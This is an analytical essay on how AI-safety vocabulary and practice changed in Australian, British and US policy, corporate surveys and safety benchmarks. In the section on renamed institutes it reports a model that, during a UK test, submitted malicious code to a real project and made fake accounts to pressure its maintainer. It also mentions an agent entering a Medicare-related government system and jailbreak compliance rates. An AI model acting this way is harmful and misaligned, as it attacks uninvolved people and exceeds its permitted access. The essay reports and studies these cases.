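The full version kept more of the rule on permission to deploy. In both the old standard and the full version, the person accountable for the system must give permission, and the full version adds that they must give reasons based on test results. But the old standard also required the system to meet *all* its acceptance criteria first, and the new item doesn't repeat this. A manager could therefore approve a tool that had failed a test, as long as they explained why. Foundations has no formal approval step.

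Red teaming shows why a search for words can mislead. The old standard was written mainly for *deployers*, organisations that use AI in their products and services, and required red teaming or similar tests for systems based on large language models. The full version of the new guidance still uses the phrase "red teaming", but only as one example of a safety evaluation, and marks the item for developers of general-purpose AI. An insurer that buys a chatbot is no longer clearly expected to do it. The short version, Foundations (National Artificial Intelligence Centre, *Guidance for AI Adoption*, 2025), never uses the phrase, but it tells every organisation to check that its controls hold "even when someone deliberately tries to break or bypass them", which is red teaming. Here the short version sets a higher expectation for the insurer than the full one does, though only as a "next step".

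The old standard required independent auditors and said that the team that developed a system should not lead its audit. The crosswalk matches this with an instruction to decide whether audits are needed and to conduct them if so, with no mention of independence. A neighbouring item requires independent review of tests for riskier uses and general-purpose systems, but the reviewers can be employees. In Foundations this becomes "Consider getting independent testing", so an organisation that considers it and decides against it has still followed the guidance.

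At least one requirement seems to have been lost. The old standard required organisations to keep auditable logs of their monitoring. The crosswalk refers readers to a part of the introduction about documentation and record keeping, but the full version's introduction has no such part. Other references also point to sections that don't exist. For the information that developers should share with customers, the crosswalk refers readers to item 4.5.2, but practice 4 ends at section 4.4. The material is in 4.3.2, so this is probably a numbering mistake, though an awkward one for companies that had built their procedures around the old numbers.

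The new guidance is also stronger in some ways. It extends to developers, who should test their models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks. Organisations should report serious incidents and decide in advance what would make them shut a system down. But a risk assessment must now consider the consequences of *not* deploying a system, and the new guidance drops the old standard's warning against using the benefits of AI to overlook its harms.

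There is a reasonable case for the shorter text. The centre reports that most industry stakeholders wanted guidance that was easier to understand and act on, especially for small businesses. It also reports that a national survey had found a gap between what companies said about responsible AI and what they did. Rasche and Gilbert listed scarce resources among the conditions that make decoupling likely, and a café owner who won't read 116 items might act on a list of 13. But this argument is much stronger for Foundations than for the full version, whose specialist readers could have handled a threshold.

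The full version still uses the word "guardrail", but for features that make a chatbot refuse certain tasks, and it lists "dynamic guardrails" beside controls on which tools an AI system can use. The word had returned to its engineering sense after a year in which the government used it for management processes. In the title, "adoption" replaced "safety".

### The law that was dropped

On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which confirmed that it would not introduce the mandatory guardrails. In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, written the same day, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the plan "a major reversal" for this reason. The plan's section on safety, *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), describes existing laws as "robust" and makes them the foundation for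 dealing with AI risks. Fifteen months earlier the same department had found the regulatory system unfit for those risks.

The plan did create an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test AI systems and advise ministers and regulators. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) put its funding at A$29.9 million. The security practitioner's essay points out that the institute can't enforce anything, so it could find that a hiring tool was unfair but would have to persuade another body to act.

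Lawyers and researchers disagreed about the decision. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, one critic compared reliance on existing law to regulating drones with road rules, because AI agents carry out tasks as well as producing text. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, welcomed the plan because it looks for gaps in existing law before adding new laws. Selvadurai has a point, since a company that discriminates against job applicants is already breaking the law whether or not it uses AI. But such laws mostly apply after the harm, and only if somebody notices it, whereas the mandatory guardrails would have required tests beforehand.

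The reversal also caused a problem, whichever policy was better. ADM+S Centre's *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* argues that erratic policy is bad for innovation, and quotes a government minister on the value of "regulatory certainty". Companies that had done nothing saved the money that others had spent preparing for conformity assessments that never came. Managers may remember this the next time a government describes a voluntary standard as a preview of the law.

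### Compulsory rules return

In April 2026 the Australian Government repeated, in its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), that established laws would remain the foundation. In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, proposed mandatory rules, but these covered the power and water used by large data centres, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). A week later ministers published a list of AI safety priorities that included consumer protection and a digital duty of care, as Carolino reported in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026).

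On 10 November Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia and a new regulator to oversee them. Companies would have to report security breaches and let independent evaluators check *frontier* models, the most capable ones, according to *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026). The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into a government system connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, in June. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) calls the system a database, while *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) describes it more specifically as a portal for Medicare statistics.

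As of early December 2026, Australia has announced six AI safety obligations but has not made them law, although the headline of Mills's article is "Australia Legislates Six AI Safety Obligations". According to the article, the government expects to introduce legislation in early 2027 and has not yet specified the penalties.

The new plan would bring back an outside check, which was roughly the purpose of the tenth mandatory guardrail. But the 2024 proposal covered anyone who developed or used AI in a high-risk setting, while the 2026 obligations are for frontier AI companies. The earlier proposal would clearly have covered an employer whose hiring tool rejects women unfairly, but the new obligations probably don't. Everyone could see the security breach in June, whereas most unfair rejections go unseen.

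### Institutes with new names

Britain and the United States changed their words in 2025, and in both countries some of the work carried on.

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. At the launch, the government said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. On 14 February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also said that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little on bias, so the government either cut real work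 or publicly disavowed work the institute had barely done.

The UK AI Security Institute continued to research alignment after it adopted the word "security". In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why, and published the results that October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, even though the model often described attacking as harmful when asked separately. The investigation is alignment research in the strict sense, but it is also evidence of a mistake in the institute's work, because the incident happened during the institute's own test, with internet access switched on.

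The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, which writes technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he told the centre to evaluate risks from cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the old institute had also studied. That September the centre published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared Chinese and American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are ordinary safety tests, but the centre now presented them as part of a contest with China.

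Other work did lose its place among the government's priorities. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent a new agreement to the outside researchers who worked with the institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, dropped a request for tools to trace where digital content came from, and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In July the White House told NIST, in *America's AI Action Plan*, to revise its framework for managing AI risks and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The agreement showed researchers which work the government no longer wanted to be associated with, though some may have continued the same studies under other headings.

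The Pentagon kept the phrase "responsible AI" but changed its meaning. It had adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2022 strategy gave its offices tasks such as testing systems and training staff. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a new AI strategy in which he promised to clarify "responsible AI" by replacing utopian idealism with "hard-nosed realism". He rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services. Staff were supposed to exercise judgement about lawful uses under the older principles, but the new contract language prevents suppliers from excluding any of those uses. The strategy does not show how many of the earlier reviews and tests still take place.

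The table sorts these cases by what happened to the word and what happened to the practice. For a government, "practice" here means the work it does and the work it requires of others.

| | Practice kept | Practice dropped or narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Word kept | Australia's "responsible AI" guidance: list of systems, engagement with affected people | The Pentagon's "responsible AI": limits beyond what the law requires |
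| Word dropped | Britain's "safety" institute: model tests and alignment research. The American institute: tests for cyber and weapons risks | Australia's mandatory "guardrails": compulsory tests and conformity assessments. NIST's agreement with partners: fairness, tracing of content |

A government can appear in more than one cell because it can treat two practices under one word differently. The American case also suggests a pattern in what survives. Governments kept tests for risks they could describe as threats to national security, and gave up work on fairness. This may depend more on who benefits than on the words. Defence ministries want to know about cyberattacks whichever party governs, while people whom an algorithm treats unfairly have fewer powerful allies.

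### Governments as users of AI

Governments also use AI themselves, and they are responsible for any gap between words and practice in that use. Since September 2024, an Australian policy has required most federal agencies to name officials accountable for AI and to publish an AI transparency statement. The statement must give the agency's reasons for using AI, describe the kinds of use, and explain how the agency monitors them and protects the public from harm. Agencies must review their statements at least once a year.

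This is more than many companies disclose, and it gives journalists and members of parliament something to ask about. But an agency can meet the requirement by describing its processes in general terms. It doesn't have to publish error rates or say which systems it tested and rejected. Suppose a benefits agency states that staff review all decisions made with AI. Readers can't tell whether each review takes twenty minutes or ten seconds. Agencies could therefore comply fully with the policy while readers learn very little, which is the danger Bromley and Powell describe in their account of means-ends decoupling.

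In New York City, outsiders could check the product. On 16 October 2023 Mayor Eric Adams published an AI Action Plan with 37 actions for the responsible use of AI in city government. In the same announcement he launched a trial chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The following March Colin Lecher of The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the chatbot and reported the results in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law*. The chatbot said that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

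The city had the policy and the faulty chatbot on the same day. That isn't enough to conclude that the policy was only a symbol, since many of the 37 actions were still to come and the city had labelled the chatbot a trial. But a test with a few dozen common questions about housing, wages and payments would probably have caught these errors, and the city already employed people who knew the answers. After the report, the city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, which made business owners responsible for checking answers about rules they had come to the chatbot to learn.

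Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupling was harder where outsiders could inspect the product. The chatbot case supports their view, since Lecher could test the chatbot with only a web browser. Nobody could test a benefits agency's internal system that way, and the city's separate law on audits of hiring tools covers software that applicants never see working.

### Promises between governments, and the appeal of symbols

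On 9 November 2026, the day before Albanese's announcement, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

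The promise to share alerts about serious incidents is specific enough that other signers might notice if one of them broke it. The promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is much harder to break, because the Call lets each signer decide what is appropriate. The Call's name includes both "safety" and "security", so signers didn't have to choose between the words that Britain had swapped the year before. Vague wording probably helped the Call get sixteen signatures, as it helped the Principles for Responsible Management Education get hundreds.

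Ramoglou and colleagues argue that policymakers may want only the symbol of a practice, whereas most research on decoupling assumes that governments want the practice itself and that organisations try to get away with the symbol. A minister can announce principles within weeks and get publicity for it, but a good inspection service takes years to build and gets attention mainly when it fails.

The Paris Call and New York's plan are compatible with this argument, though neither proves it. Britain's institute is a counterexample, because the government gave up a well-known symbol and kept paying for the tests. Australia in 2025 doesn't fit well either. If the government had wanted only a symbol, it could have kept the ten voluntary guardrails, which cost it almost nothing, and quietly dropped the law. Instead it publicly gave up both. A simpler explanation is that by then it wanted investment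 and faster adoption of AI more than it wanted to look strict.

The argument works better as an explanation of the details, such as why the Australian government settled the headings of its guardrails before deciding who would enforce them, and why it announced a regulator in 2026 before announcing any penalties. But governments that intend to regulate also announce plans before working out the details, so the order of events doesn't show whether a government intends to regulate or is making a symbolic gesture. The bill expected in early 2027 will be better evidence. Fines large enough to matter to OpenAI, and a budget for inspectors who can examine its models, would suggest that the government intends to regulate.

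## What is lost when the words travel?

Australia published a crosswalk when it rewrote its guidance. Nobody does this when a consultancy adopts a laboratory's term for its sales page, so the next best option is to compare an early use of the term with a later one.

Somebody who calls an AI system safe ought to be able to explain why it might fail, how often it does, what result would stop its release, who has the authority to stop it, and how certain they are of these answers. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that looks for fractures in X-rays. The radiologists know that it is less accurate on images from older scanners. In their tests it missed 20 of 500 fractures, or 4%. They have agreed to withdraw it if it misses more than 5%, and the head of radiology can do so at any time. They also know that 500 fractures are too few to be sure the true rate is below 5%, because it could plausibly be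 anywhere from 2.6% to 6.1%. In its annual report, the hospital writes only that it uses AI safely, so readers learn none of these details.

### Four terms at both ends

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) defines alignment as "how well AI systems follow the goals of their operators", without misinterpretations or unintended consequences. By this definition, alignment fails when a system misreads a goal or pursues it in a way nobody wanted. On BCG's sales page and in McKinsey's 2024 list of guardrails, alignment mostly means fitting a company's purpose, values or brand, and neither mentions the worry that a system might pursue the wrong goal.

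Researchers began this change themselves. Ren and colleagues describe critics who say that alignment has become "business alignment", with researchers first reducing human values to people's preferences between answers, and then to preferences about tasks such as summarising and copy editing. Ren and colleagues think this argument, like several others they list, can't settle anything without measurements. But if the critics are right, a consultant's use of "aligned" to mean "good at what the customer wants" is fairly close to what the standard tests measured.

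A mention of red teaming can also leave out the details that would make it informative. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied public documents collected from three AI companies by July 2025. In one of them, OpenAI promised to red-team its models "before release". The timing matters because tests after release come too late for the first users. But the phrase doesn't specify which findings would lead OpenAI to postpone a release. OpenAI has a separate framework for such decisions, so its practice may involve more than the phrase describes, but a bank that copies the phrase into its own policy won't get the framework with it.

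Engineers say a human is *in* the loop when a system can't act until a person approves, and *on* the loop when the system acts by itself and a person can only interrupt it. The heading "maintain human control" in Australia's 2025 guidance could cover either arrangement. Both also depend on how much time the person has for each decision. De and colleagues quote a Google document which warned that people might "place more faith in its correctness than is warranted", and which therefore at least kept the reason why human review fails. They see such passages as moving part of the burden of safety to users, who can distrust an answer but can't withdraw the product.

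The word "safety" has lost the most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of AI safety as an "endeavor dedicated to preventing or mitigating harms from AI systems". It contrasts the field with older branches of safety engineering, where people estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm and express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. OpenAI's commitment to "keeping powerful AI safe and broadly beneficial" includes neither a probability nor a specific harm.

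The table shows where each kind of information has survived and where it has been lost. The Google and OpenAI examples come from De and colleagues' collection, and the rest come from texts discussed earlier.

| Information | A text that keeps it | A text that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system might fail | Google's example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet | BCG's "align with organizational purpose" |
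| Measured error rate | The scores in developers' system cards | McKinsey's account of the chatbot at ING |
| Threshold that would stop a release | Meta's ban on releasing models at its "high" risk level | Australia's "clear acceptance criteria" |
| Person or body with authority to stop it | NVIDIA's independent committee for the riskiest models | Australia's short guidance, which has no approval step |
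| Stated uncertainty | OpenAI's admission that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" | AWS's claim to block "up to 88%" of harmful content |

In these examples, the developers kept more of the terms' original meaning than the people who sold or explained AI to other organisations. The five pairs were chosen to illustrate a point, so they can't show how common this is. The comparison is also a little unfair to the consultancies, because slogans are short and research definitions don't include error rates either.

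Consultants often had no margin of error to pass on, because the original research didn't give one. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Benchmark developers typically gave no confidence intervals, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks separated serious harms from minor ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such problems, cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in general. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

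A measured rate can also mislead if people forget how often the situation arises. Yu and colleagues cite Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. The two rates look similar, but in a large collection of real conversations, hateful requests were nearly three times as common as requests about self-harm. Multiplying the share of requests the model answered by how common they were gives, per 100,000 requests, about 1 harmful exchange about self-harm and about 7 involving hate.

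### Who answers for the harm?

De and colleagues studied which subjects AI companies raise when they discuss safety. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept the top 25 relevant results for each company. Of these 75 documents, 38 were blog-style updates, 28 were opinion pieces and 9 were help pages or research. They labelled passages by subject and then by how the company argued, using critical discourse analysis, a method for studying how language supports someone's power.

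Their main finding depends on a distinction between two words that companies often use together. They use *responsibility* to mean a duty to prevent harm, and *accountability* to mean having to explain and justify harm that has already happened. The companies wrote a great deal about responsibility and shared it out among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but they were much vaguer about who would face consequences after something went wrong. Google called safety work "a collective effort" and advised governments to be cautious about legal liability, because the wrong rules might "place unfair blame" or stifle innovation. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

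Authority was also vague in places. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee and named its members, who included the chief executive, Sam Altman. The committee was "responsible for making recommendations", which is less than the power to stop a release. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would be able to delay releases, so one announcement is a poor guide to the powers a committee ends up with.

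De and colleagues acknowledge the study's main limit, which is that they read only what three companies chose to publish. They describe their readings as interpretive and not generalisable. A company could be vague about accountability on its website and clear in its contracts, or the reverse. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI companies are vaguer than drug companies or airlines.

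De and colleagues' method sometimes leaves a company no good option. They write that the companies "created leeway for failures" by stressing how unpredictable AI is. Perhaps the companies did, but careful readers should want them to state uncertainty, and leaving it out would be overclaiming. The criticism is more convincing on accountability, where the companies could have named someone responsible and mostly didn't.

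### What a metaphor brings with it

De and colleagues also collected the companies' comparisons. Anthropic argued that AI needs evaluations by pointing to the radiation monitors in nuclear power stations and the test flights of new aircraft. This is a reasonable argument for testing, but a nuclear power station also has outside inspectors who can order it to shut down, and a reader may assume that AI has them too.

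The word "guardrail" carries assumptions from the roadside in the same way, and it is one of many metaphors for AI. Matthijs Maas's review *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies, including a black box, a brain, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas argues that metaphors affect a technology at every stage, from what engineers try to build to how judges apply old laws to it. Lawmakers who think of AI as a product will probably turn to product safety law, which can miss both risks that arise during development and damage to people's rights that doesn't count as consumer harm. In a copyright case, artists called image generators "sophisticated collage tools". Their opponents preferred a comparison that sounds much less like theft, in which the model is an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture.

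Metaphors influence people's views but don't determine them. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law-and-order policies, but the majority was larger among those who read the beast version. Readers of the virus version put more emphasis on policies like those used in public health. Changing the word "guardrail" might have a similar effect.

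### Safetywashing

A number can lose its meaning just as a word can. Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as progress in safety. Somebody can do this innocently by reporting a score from a test whose description mentions "safety", when the score would have risen anyway as models got bigger.

To find out which tests were open to this, they collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and they used each model's result on it as its "capabilities score". They then compared the models' ranking by capabilities score with their ranking on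 each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising models on hard tasks | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgement | 82.2% |
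| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not flattering the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

The benchmarks are scored so that higher always means safer. More capable models scored lower on the tests of flattery and biological weapons knowledge, because they flattered users more and knew more about the weapons. Scores on around half the benchmarks rose with capability. MT-Bench was one of these, which gives some support to the complaint about "business alignment".

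One of their examples shows how this can happen inside a formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. In a simple case with invented numbers, one model is right 95% of the time but always claims to be 85% sure, and another is right 60% of the time and always claims to be 60% sure. The second is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus accuracy multiplied by the error rate:

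- First model: (0.95 − 0.85)² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0575
- Second model: (0.60 − 0.60)² + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The first model gets the better score because it is more accurate, although its confidence is wrong. Across real language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, and Ren and colleagues accept that such problems will probably shrink as models improve. They object to companies taking credit for safety work they haven't done, and to researchers spending effort on problems that would have gone away anyway. They also borrow a term from psychology, the *jangle fallacy*, for the mistake of thinking that two things differ because they have different names,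 which is also the subject of much of the research on management fashion.

Those models were from 2024 or earlier. In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 benchmarks for their main analysis, to see whether tests with the same subject agree with one another. Tests of general ability agreed so strongly that "reasoning" and "knowledge" tests were hard to tell apart. Safety tests often disagreed. Two tests of bias, or two tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, could rank the same models quite differently. How a test was scored sometimes predicted its results better than its intended subject did.

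Recent commercial releases often include accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a strong link with capability only for the BBQ questions that do have a clear answer, so the two studies don't fully agree. Either way, a company that reports only BBQ accuracy tells its customers little about bias.

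Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Llama-3.1-8B ranked first of 18 models at declining harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records, so its makers could have called it the safest or the least safe, depending on which test they chose.

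Wang and colleagues also weaken any simple version of the safetywashing charge. Whether R-Judge tracked general knowledge depended on which of its scores they used. Two of the benchmarks had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when they looked at 18. Desai and colleagues warn that weak agreement between safety tests may reflect the many sides of safety rather than bad tests. So the later work supports Ren and colleagues on particular benchmarks, but it also suggests a more basic problem. Two people who report a "safety score" may be measuring different things, whether or not capability explains the scores.

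### What the words pick up

Scholars of *translation* reject the picture assumed so far, in which the laboratory's meaning is the original and later meanings are damaged copies. "Travels of Ideas", by Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges (in Czarniawska and Sevón, eds., *Translating Organizational Change*, 1996), argues that people in each organisation remake an idea to suit their own needs, traditions and means, and that the idea couldn't move if they didn't.

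Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist (2017), in *Barbara Czarniawska*, describe how an idea travels between organisations. Someone turns the idea into an object that can travel, such as a buzzword or a set of slides. A colleague elsewhere sees the slides and argues that their own organisation needs something similar. The idea becomes a budget line and a task force, then software, manuals and training courses. If people repeat the new actions until they take them for granted, the idea has become an institution. Nobody can foresee the result, and Corvellec and Eriksson-Zetterquist stress that an unplanned result can be as good as the planned one.

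Suppose an insurer's director hears a talk about red teaming and pays for two weeks of it. The testers know insurance but nothing about biological weapons, and they discover that the company's chatbot promises refunds that its policies don't allow. An AI laboratory would not have looked for this problem. The company's customers benefit even though the meaning of red teaming has narrowed. The hospitals that adapted total quality management to their own needs, and became more efficient, are a real example of this.

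AI researchers are also badly placed to defend the original meanings, since they borrowed "red teaming" from other fields and changed it themselves. Nielsen, Mathiassen and Newell (2022) argue in *Multidirectional Idea Travelling Across an Organizational Field* that ideas travel in several directions at once and change as they pass between different kinds of people. For example, a laboratory could adopt the insurer's refund test as part of its next evaluation.

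The vocabulary also brings in people and money. A company can't easily advertise a job that has no name, and "responsible AI" gave H&M a job title. In *Trends and Fashions in Management Studies*, Czarniawska and Panozzo (2008) defend fashion in general as a way for organisations to experiment with new practices before any of them become permanent.

Translation theory is much better at explaining why meanings change than at helping anyone judge the change. If every new version is a translation, so is an "alignment" filter that keeps a chatbot's tone on brand. The filter may well be useful, but a change of meaning does most harm when people keep the confidence that the old meaning had earned. A director who has read about alignment research may believe that somebody has checked whether the system pursues the wrong goals, when nobody has. The insurer's version of red teaming carries less of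 this risk, provided the company tells people that it tested for refunds.

Vagueness also has its uses. Maas notes that a broad term such as "ethical AI" can let people support the same policy for different reasons, which legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement. Czarniawska and Panozzo add that people can't negotiate unless they at least believe they are speaking about the same thing. The hospital with the X-ray tool could therefore set up an AI safety committee before its members had agreed on what "safety" means. But the committee must eventually decide whether to keep a tool that misses somewhere between 2.6% and 6.1% of fractures when the limit is 5%, and by then its members need to have agreed which of them can switch it off.

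## How much practice has followed the words?

Most evidence about responsible AI inside companies comes from asking their managers. According to these managers, a large majority of companies now have a programme, but estimates of how many do the work thoroughly range from under 2% to 25%. The few researchers who have checked from outside had to rely mainly on published documents.

### From 52% to 85%

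The best-known figures come from joint surveys by BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review*. In 2022, 52% of respondents said their organisation had a responsible AI programme. In 2025, 85% of 1,221 respondents in 70 countries said theirs was implementing one. The share with "fully mature" programmes rose more slowly, from 16% to 25%, and BCG concluded that most organisations were adopting responsible AI only on the surface.

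If the newcomers had mostly adopted just the label, mature companies should have become a smaller share of the companies with a programme. Assuming that every mature company has a programme, they made up 16/52 (31%) of adopters in 2022 and 25/85 (29%) in 2025. A difference of under two points could easily be chance in samples of this size. On these figures, later adopters look only slightly less likely to be mature than early ones, if at all, a smaller difference than the two-stage model of adoption would predict.

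The ratio could still hide a large difference, because early adopters had three more years to improve. If 25 of every 52 early programmes had matured by 2025, they would account for all the mature programmes in the later survey, and the newcomers would have none. BCG doesn't report maturity by programme age, so this remains possible.

Even then, the newcomers might deserve some patience. About 72% of the programmes in the 2025 survey were less than three years old. A bank that started last autumn may have written its policy but not yet finished its first round of tests, and a 2025 survey can't distinguish it from a bank that never intends to test anything.

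The ages also raise a doubt about the comparison. About 28% of programmes were more than three years old, which means about 24% of all companies (28% of 85%) had one that old. But 52% of companies supposedly had a programme roughly three years earlier, so more than half of those early programmes seem to be missing from the later figures. Some had probably just begun in 2022 and were still less than three years old in 2025. Other companies may have dropped their programmes and started again after ChatGPT, or may count a programme's age from its latest change of name. Or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of company, in which case the rise from 52% to 85% is uncertain.

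The baseline figure for maturity is also uncertain. BCG (2022) described 16% of organisations as "Leaders", which Renieris, Kiron and Mills call the most mature in scale and scope. But BCG also reported in the same press release that 25% had comprehensive programmes, and that 79% of the organisations with a programme had one of limited scale and scope. The table shows what each figure implies.

| Measure | Share of all organisations | Share of those with a programme |
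|---|---|---|
| 2022, programme not limited in scale and scope | 11% | 21% |
| 2022, "Leaders" | 16% | 31% |
| 2022, "comprehensive" programme | 25% | 48% |
| 2025, "fully mature" | 25% | 29% |

The share of adopters with mature programmes rose, hardly changed or fell by two-fifths, depending on which 2022 figure is the right comparison. BCG used the middle figure, and its article on the 2025 survey doesn't define "fully mature". The growth in programmes is too large for even sizeable errors in the figures to explain, but such errors might explain the growth in mature ones.

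### An index with half marks for plans

Australia has a more detailed survey, the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), sponsored by the government's National AI Centre. In April and May 2025, the research firm Fifth Quadrant questioned AI decision-makers at 418 organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI. Respondents said which of 45 specific practices, such as testing systems regularly or letting people challenge an AI decision, their organisation had carried out or planned.

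The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than the year before. Fifth Quadrant sorted the organisations into four groups: Emerging (below 25), Developing (25 to 49), Implementing (50 to 69) and Leading (70 or more). Developing was the largest group, with 48% of organisations, while 12% were Leading.

Fifth Quadrant's scoring can rank a company that has only made plans above one that has carried out nearly half the practices. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has carried out and one for each it only plans. The points are then rescaled so that each of five subjects, such as fairness and transparency, counts for 20 of the 100. A company that plans all 45 practices but has carried out none gets 10 out of 20 on every subject, and its total of 50 puts it in the Implementing group. A company that plans nothing further but has carried out 21 practices, just under half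 of those in three subjects and exactly half in the other two, scores 47 and falls into the lower Developing group.

Few real companies are likely to be that extreme, but plans do raise the published scores. Fifth Quadrant reports the average number of practices carried out in each group, from four or five among the Emerging to 32 or 33 among the Leading. Weighting these by group size gives an overall average of about 14 practices out of 45, or 32%. So about 11 of the average organisation's 43 points probably come from things it hasn't done yet. The average member of the Implementing group has carried out 18 or 19 practices, about 41% of the list, and would probably be in the group below without credit for its plans.

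A company with a budget and a date for its first bias test arguably deserves half marks, since it is in a different position from one that has never considered testing. But the survey records only whether a company says it plans to do something, and a respondent can easily report a plan that has neither a budget nor a date.

Of the organisations surveyed for the index, 94% said they had some AI standard or guideline in place, and 33% named the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, whose first guardrail requires organisations to name someone responsible for AI. Yet only 25% of the whole sample had clearly designated roles for responsible AI. Even if all of that 25% used the standard, another 8% of the sample, about a quarter of those claiming to use it, had not met its first guardrail. The true proportion is probably higher, since some organisations with designated roles presumably don't use the standard.

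### Do companies overrate themselves?

Fifth Quadrant's findings have differed from year to year. Its *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* surveyed 413 organisations about 38 practices. On average, 78% agreed with flattering statements about their own AI, while 29% had carried out a matching practice. Fifth Quadrant called this 49-point difference a "say-do" gap, and also saw "misplaced optimism" among the less mature organisations.

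The gap depends heavily on how Fifth Quadrant matched practices to statements. For example, 82% agreed that their AI systems were "human centered at their core", and Fifth Quadrant matched this statement to assessing risks and opportunities for human rights, which 22% had done. A company that makes software for scheduling deliveries might design it carefully around its drivers without assessing human rights. The average of 29% also covers only eight practices. If Fifth Quadrant had included documentation of how the AI was developed, which 49% of organisations had, the gap would have been smaller.

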